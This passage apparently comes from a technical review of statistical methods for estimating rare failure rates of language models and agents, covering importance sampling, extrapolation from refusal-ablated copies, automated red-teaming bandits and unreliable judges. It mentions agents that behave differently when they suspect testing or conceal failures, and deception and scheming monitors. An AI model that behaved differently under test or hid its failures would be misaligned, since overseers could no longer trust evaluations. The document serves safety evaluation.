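2. Calculate how much the variation in each arm's responses affects the final estimate.
3. Divide the remaining samples in proportion to these effects, with a fixed share spread equally over all the arms.
4. Calculate the estimate from the new samples alone.

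With six model calls per run and 400 samples per arm, this method's squared errors for two of the six language models were 1.38 and 1.77 times those of equal allocation. The short pilots had missed rare but important outcomes, as in the four-type example. An "anchored" version bases half of the allocation on the pilot's estimate of how often the workflow reaches each arm. Its squared error was 6% to 9% of that from equal allocation.

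The results were mixed on questions about financial reports. With Phi-4-mini and six calls per run, the anchored version's squared error was 29% to 64% of that of complete runs with the same budget. With Qwen3-4B and three calls per run, complete runs were more accurate at the larger budgets. Qwen3-4B made errors so rarely that pilots seldom found any, and anyone testing for rare agent failures would face the same problem.

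Bourigault and colleagues sampled from fixed response distributions instead of calling the models live. Some workflows included simulated calculator faults, but they name tool failures and multi-turn safety tests as next targets. They also prove that, if fewer than 10% of runs fall short of a perfect score, the average score of the worst 10% of runs depends only on the overall average. When failures are this rare, the best allocation for estimating the mean is also the best for estimating the tail.

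### Predicting a rare rate from a common one

Pernice and Aranguri avoid importance weights by measuring a failure where it is common and extrapolating to where it is rare. They combine the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. A parameter α sets the mix, from 0 (only the altered copy) to 1 (only the original model). They first sample ten answers at each value of α to find where the model complies with a harmful request about half the time. They then raise α from there towards 1, sampling up to 100 answers at each value, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

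Extrapolation was tested on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as naive Monte Carlo did, with up to 30 times fewer sampled responses. But this test measures only ranking, so a method whose estimates were all 100 times too high could still separate the groups perfectly.

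One reply to the study describes how extrapolation could underestimate a failure rate. Suppose a model uses one insult in 1 of every million answers and a second insult in 1 of every 100,000, while the altered copy uses only the first. Extrapolation would then give about 10⁻⁶, but the true rate of insults is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The reply suggests capping how much more likely the altered model can make any token. Pernice and Aranguri answered that this was closer to importance sampling, since it changes the distribution the tester samples from.

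*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) extends this approach. It compares a model before and after training that makes a failure rarer, then extrapolates the difference in the opposite direction to create models that fail more often. In its example, Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens, and fails if the code uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. The parameter α is −1 for the safer version, 0 for the earlier one, and positive for the extrapolated models, which fail more often than either.

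ALE first generates unjudged completions at several settings and measures how far each has moved from the earlier model. This helps it choose a setting α* where failures are common but not yet almost universal. It then judges about 1,000 new completions at that setting. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing completions, so the slope s of its logarithm equals the average slope of ln p(y) over the failures. The predicted rate at another setting β is

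P(β) = P(α*) × exp[s(β − α*)].

In one batch at α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions (12%) failed. If s were 2, the predicted rates would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the earlier model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the safer one. The formula assumes the slope is constant over the whole distance.

In 37 of 41 comparisons, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The same completions also give an importance sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two methods. The table shows five of the 12 comparisons in which the model wrote whole functions. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared in the amplified sample.

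| Failure rate, direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling was accurate when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the tested model, but could be wrong by a factor of nearly 80 when it didn't. Extrapolation was more accurate when the mistakes differed, but was still too low by a factor of about eight in one case. The tester cannot know how many of the tested model's mistakes the amplified model covers without a large direct count, so a wide gap between the two estimates is a useful warning. These results are for short pieces of code written for fixed prompts, and the method requires the token probabilities of both models.

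### When a plain count is enough

Before building a proposal, a tester can run the agent as deployed to see whether failures are rare. If the agent takes an unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, the estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Importance sampling would add little, because another few hundred ordinary runs would narrow the interval considerably.

Reichherzer and colleagues give examples of such counts by developers and researchers. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reports that a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 prompts, or about 170 answers. That is enough to estimate the flagging rate with a relative error of 8%. In a study of anti-scheming training, 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini produced no cases of "misgrading", the misconduct being tested for. By the rule of three, this only puts the rate below about 1.1 × 10⁻³.

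### A full design

For an agent whose failures are too rare to count, the tools described so far fit together as follows:

1. Define the failure as a check on the record of a run, such as whether the agent deleted files outside its own folder.
2. Divide deployment into families of tasks and estimate each family's share, s, from usage logs.
3. Choose several arms for each family: the ordinary agent, environments with more faults or ambiguous instructions, and altered copies of the model. Failures of older, weaker agents can suggest where to look.
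4. Run a pilot with a minimum number of runs for every arm, because an arm without failures can look misleadingly precise. A bandit algorithm can allocate the rest of the pilot.
5. Fit a mixture of arms for each family, and divide the final runs between families in proportion to s√(v/c), where v is the variance per run and c the cost.
6. Keep a share of each mixture, such as 10%, for ordinary runs as a defensive component.
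7. Fix the mixtures and the number of runs, draw fresh runs, and add up the families' estimated failure rates, each multiplied by its share.
8. Report an interval, and list the parts of deployment with too few runs to measure.

The shares in step 2 depend on who uses the agent. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates the chance of a safety violation per turn of a conversation, specifies the fraction of users who are adversarial. Suppose 1% of users are adversarial and cause a failure in one run in 1,000, and other users cause a failure in one run in a million. Then μ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and adversarial users account for 91% of it. If 2% of users were adversarial, μ would nearly double.

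The cost rule in step 5 minimises the total variance for a fixed budget. The table shows the rule applied to a coding agent with invented failure rates and a budget of a million cost units. The example uses only ordinary runs, whose variance is about equal to the failure rate.

| Family | Share | Failure rate | Cost per run | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 0.70 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 100,000 |
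| Code edits | 0.25 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 56,000 |
| Database changes | 0.05 | 10⁻³ | 9 | 75,000 |

The failure probability is 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate has a relative error of 13%. Naive Monte Carlo would have an error of 20% at the same cost, so choosing the family of tasks helps only moderately. If an altered model also reduced the variance per run for database changes by a factor of 20 at the same cost, the error would fall to about 6%. The database family would then need only about 35,000 runs, leaving more runs for the other families.

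Bourigault and colleagues give a condition for when a pilot is worth its cost. Let ρ be the pilot's share of the budget, and let A be the variance under a fixed allocation divided by the lowest possible variance. If w* stands for the best shares and w for the shares chosen after the pilot, the pilot helps when

1 + D < (1 − ρ)A, where D is the average of Σ (w* − w)²/w.

In the four-type example, A is about 1.9 for equal shares. If the pilot uses a tenth of the budget, D must be below about 0.7 for the two-stage scheme to do better than equal shares. If the pilot misses type B, and B receives 0.9% of the later runs instead of 64%, D is at least 44 for that pilot. Equal shares are therefore better unless the pilot is very likely to find B.

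The final report must also account for families that produced no failures. In the coding example with the altered model, questions about code would receive about 210,000 runs and probably show no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on this family's contribution to μ would then be 10⁻⁵, about 14 times its true contribution. Untested tasks can add far more to μ. If 0.1% of real tasks fall outside every tested family, the data alone cannot rule out an additional contribution of 10⁻³, nearly 20 times the estimate.

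Safety also affects the choice of arms. A good proposal makes destructive actions common, so the tester should run altered agents only on copies of files, accounts and services, without access to the real ones.

### Searching for failures and counting them

Dorman and colleagues separate estimation, which measures how likely rare events are, from exploration, which studies what they look like. A bandit algorithm needs a different reward for each. For exploration, the natural reward is 1 when a run reveals a new failure mode and 0 when it repeats a known one. For estimation, the reward favors low variance, so repeated failures are useful too.

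The two rewards can lead to nearly opposite allocations. Suppose routine edits make up half of an agent's tasks and fail once in 10,000 runs, always in the same way. Unusual migrations make up one task in 1,000 and fail 5% of the time, in many different ways. Each family contributes 5 × 10⁻⁵ to μ. A run on a migration is 500 times as likely to fail, so a search would concentrate on migrations until it stopped finding new failure modes there. The square-root rule instead gives routine edits 96% of the runs.

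Work on automated red teaming mostly aims to find failures. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), bandits choose combinations of harmful queries and tactics to try against a target model. Over 10,000 trials, a bandit set to exploit early successes gradually concentrated on effective combinations while still covering much of the attack space. A bandit set to explore kept its coverage steadier. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses early results and similarities between prompts to rank which prompts to run again among those that have not failed in a few attempts. It does not estimate each prompt's failure probability.

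A search can supply examples for the pilot, but the final estimate should exclude its runs. Suppose a tester runs an agent until it first fails and reports one divided by the number of runs. If the true failure probability μ is 10⁻⁴, the average report will be about μ ln(1/μ), roughly nine times the true value, because an early failure produces a very large estimate. *Helpful to a Fault* uses survival analysis, which measures the time until an event and is better suited to this kind of data.

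The tester also needs a rule for when to stop searching. If the tester finds 40 failures in ordinary runs, and five of them are each the only example of their failure mode, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure shows a new mode is 5/40. This estimate applies only if later failures come from the same distribution, so failures from a targeted search can't be used to estimate this chance in deployment.

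### Weights for a run of many turns

For a multi-turn run, let h be everything that has happened before a given turn, a the agent's next action and o the environment's response. The environment includes users, websites, files and tools. The importance weight is the product, over all turns, of

[p(a | h)/q(a | h)] × [p(o | h, a)/q(o | h, a)],

multiplied by the ratio of starting probabilities if the tester has changed those. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user that contains only the ratios for the model's own messages. The user's terms cancel because the same simulator replies in both cases.

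When an agent uses real tools, the environment terms cancel only if the environment responds the same way to the same history, whichever model is acting. This condition could fail if an altered model runs more slowly and causes time-outs, or if earlier runs have changed a shared database. The weights would then omit a ratio that the tester probably doesn't know. Restoring the environment to the same state before every run removes some of these differences.

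A tester can also change the environment and keep its probabilities in the importance weight, but small changes at every step can make the relevant runs rarer. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls, each with a 0.1% chance of an error, and the failure of interest requires exactly one error. Raising the error rate to 10% at every call reduces the share of runs with exactly one error from 4.8% to 2.9%, because most runs now have several. A better proposal leaves half of the runs unchanged and, in the other half, forces an error at one randomly chosen call. About half of all runs then have exactly one error, and each of these has a weight of 0.095.

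Even correct weights are of little use if they vary too much. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of runs needed to estimate a rare failure is roughly e^L. Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failing runs of deployment to the proposal:

L = average of ln[p(y | failure)/q(y)] over deployment failures.

For a failing run, p(y | failure) = p(y)/μ, so e^L equals 1/(μG), where G is the geometric mean of the factors by which the proposal raises the probabilities of these failures. Naive Monte Carlo has G = 1 and needs about 1/μ runs. A proposal that typically makes each failure 1,000 times more likely reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1,000.

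L is hard to keep small in long runs because the divergence adds up over tokens. If it averages 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token over 2,000 tokens, L is 20 and the tester needs about e^L, or 5 × 10⁸, runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need fewer runs for any failure with a probability above about one in 500 million. At 0.001 nats per token, L is 2 and e^L is about seven.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that the number of runs must be much larger than p(y | failure)/q(y) for nearly all of the failures that deployment would produce, so the average alone does not determine how many runs are needed. If the small differences at each token are roughly independent, the logarithm of this ratio has a variance of about 2L, which gives a standard deviation of about 6.3 for L = 20. With e²⁰ runs, about half of the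 failure probability would lie in runs that the proposal is unlikely to produce. Reducing that share to a sixth would take about 3 × 10¹¹ runs.

If a share α of whole runs comes from the ordinary agent as a defensive component, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(αμ), which is a million for α = 0.1 and μ = 10⁻⁵. The tester can also restrict changes to the model to the steps where a failure usually begins, as Angell and colleagues do when they switch back to the original model after the opening tokens.

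### Hidden probabilities and unreliable judges

Outside testers often cannot see token probabilities, so they cannot calculate the weights for an altered model. They can still choose families of tasks and change the environment, because they set the probabilities of those choices themselves. They can also use splitting or random walks that generate every step with the original model, though splitting requires them to copy an unfinished run and the state of its tools. For altered models, the developer may have to run the test or provide the token probabilities.

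A judge's false alarms can far outnumber real failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs and a judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. The judge then flags about 1,010 runs in a million, of which only ten are real failures. The tester could subtract the expected false alarms, but measuring their rate precisely enough to estimate the failure probability μ to within 10% would require running the judge on about a billion harmless runs.

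The defensive component makes these mistakes visible but can also give them large weights. Of 40,000 runs with α = 0.1, 4,000 come from the ordinary agent and produce about four false alarms. If the fitted proposal seldom produces similar runs, each false alarm has a weight close to 10, and together they add about 10⁻³ to an estimate that should be 10⁻⁵.

Giving only the flagged runs a second, more careful check takes much less work than checking every run that carefully. In the example with a million runs, people or a stricter program would review only 1,010. If the second check wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, about one false alarm would remain alongside the ten real failures. Tests that examine the result directly are better still. Reichherzer and colleagues used a parser and executable tests to decide whether code was insecure, and someone testing an agent could compare a database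 before and after the run.

To estimate the fraction of failures that the judge misses, the tester can insert known failures into the records and count how many the judge detects. If it detects 80%, dividing the estimated failure probability by 0.8 corrects for the missed failures, provided that the inserted failures are as easy to recognise as real ones. Failures that the agent conceals may be much harder to recognise.

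### When deployment differs from the test

An agent may behave differently if invented names, empty inboxes or unusual instructions suggest that it is being tested. Importance weights cannot correct for this, because they only use an altered model's runs to estimate how often the original model would fail in the same test environment. If the agent fails once in 10,000 real runs but once in a million test runs, even a perfect calculation will give the test rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of the real rate of 10⁻⁴.

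Using copies of real tasks and systems makes the test more like deployment. The tester can also compare how often the agent takes common actions in each setting, which takes far fewer runs to measure than failures do. If the agent asks for confirmation before 30% of deletions in the test but only 10% in deployment logs, the test is a poor guide to how the agent deletes files, even if the estimate's calculated error is small. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because rare failures could still differ.

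Deployment also changes after the test. If only the mix of tasks changes, the tester can recalculate μ with the new shares without running the agent again, but new kinds of tasks require new runs. In the coding example, if database changes grew from 5% to 10% of tasks and replaced questions about code, μ would rise from 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

A new version of the model changes p. The tester can reweight the old runs by calculating how likely they are under the new version, but the limit of about e^L runs applies again. Even slight differences at every token can make old records of long runs useless for estimation, though the records may still help to build the next proposal.

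A limited release provides a check that doesn't depend on the test environment. If 300,000 monitored runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability for those users and tasks is 10⁻⁵, as long as the monitoring would have caught any failure. At a million runs a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would produce about ten failures a day, while an estimate of 10⁻⁶ would predict only one, so the error would soon be noticeable.
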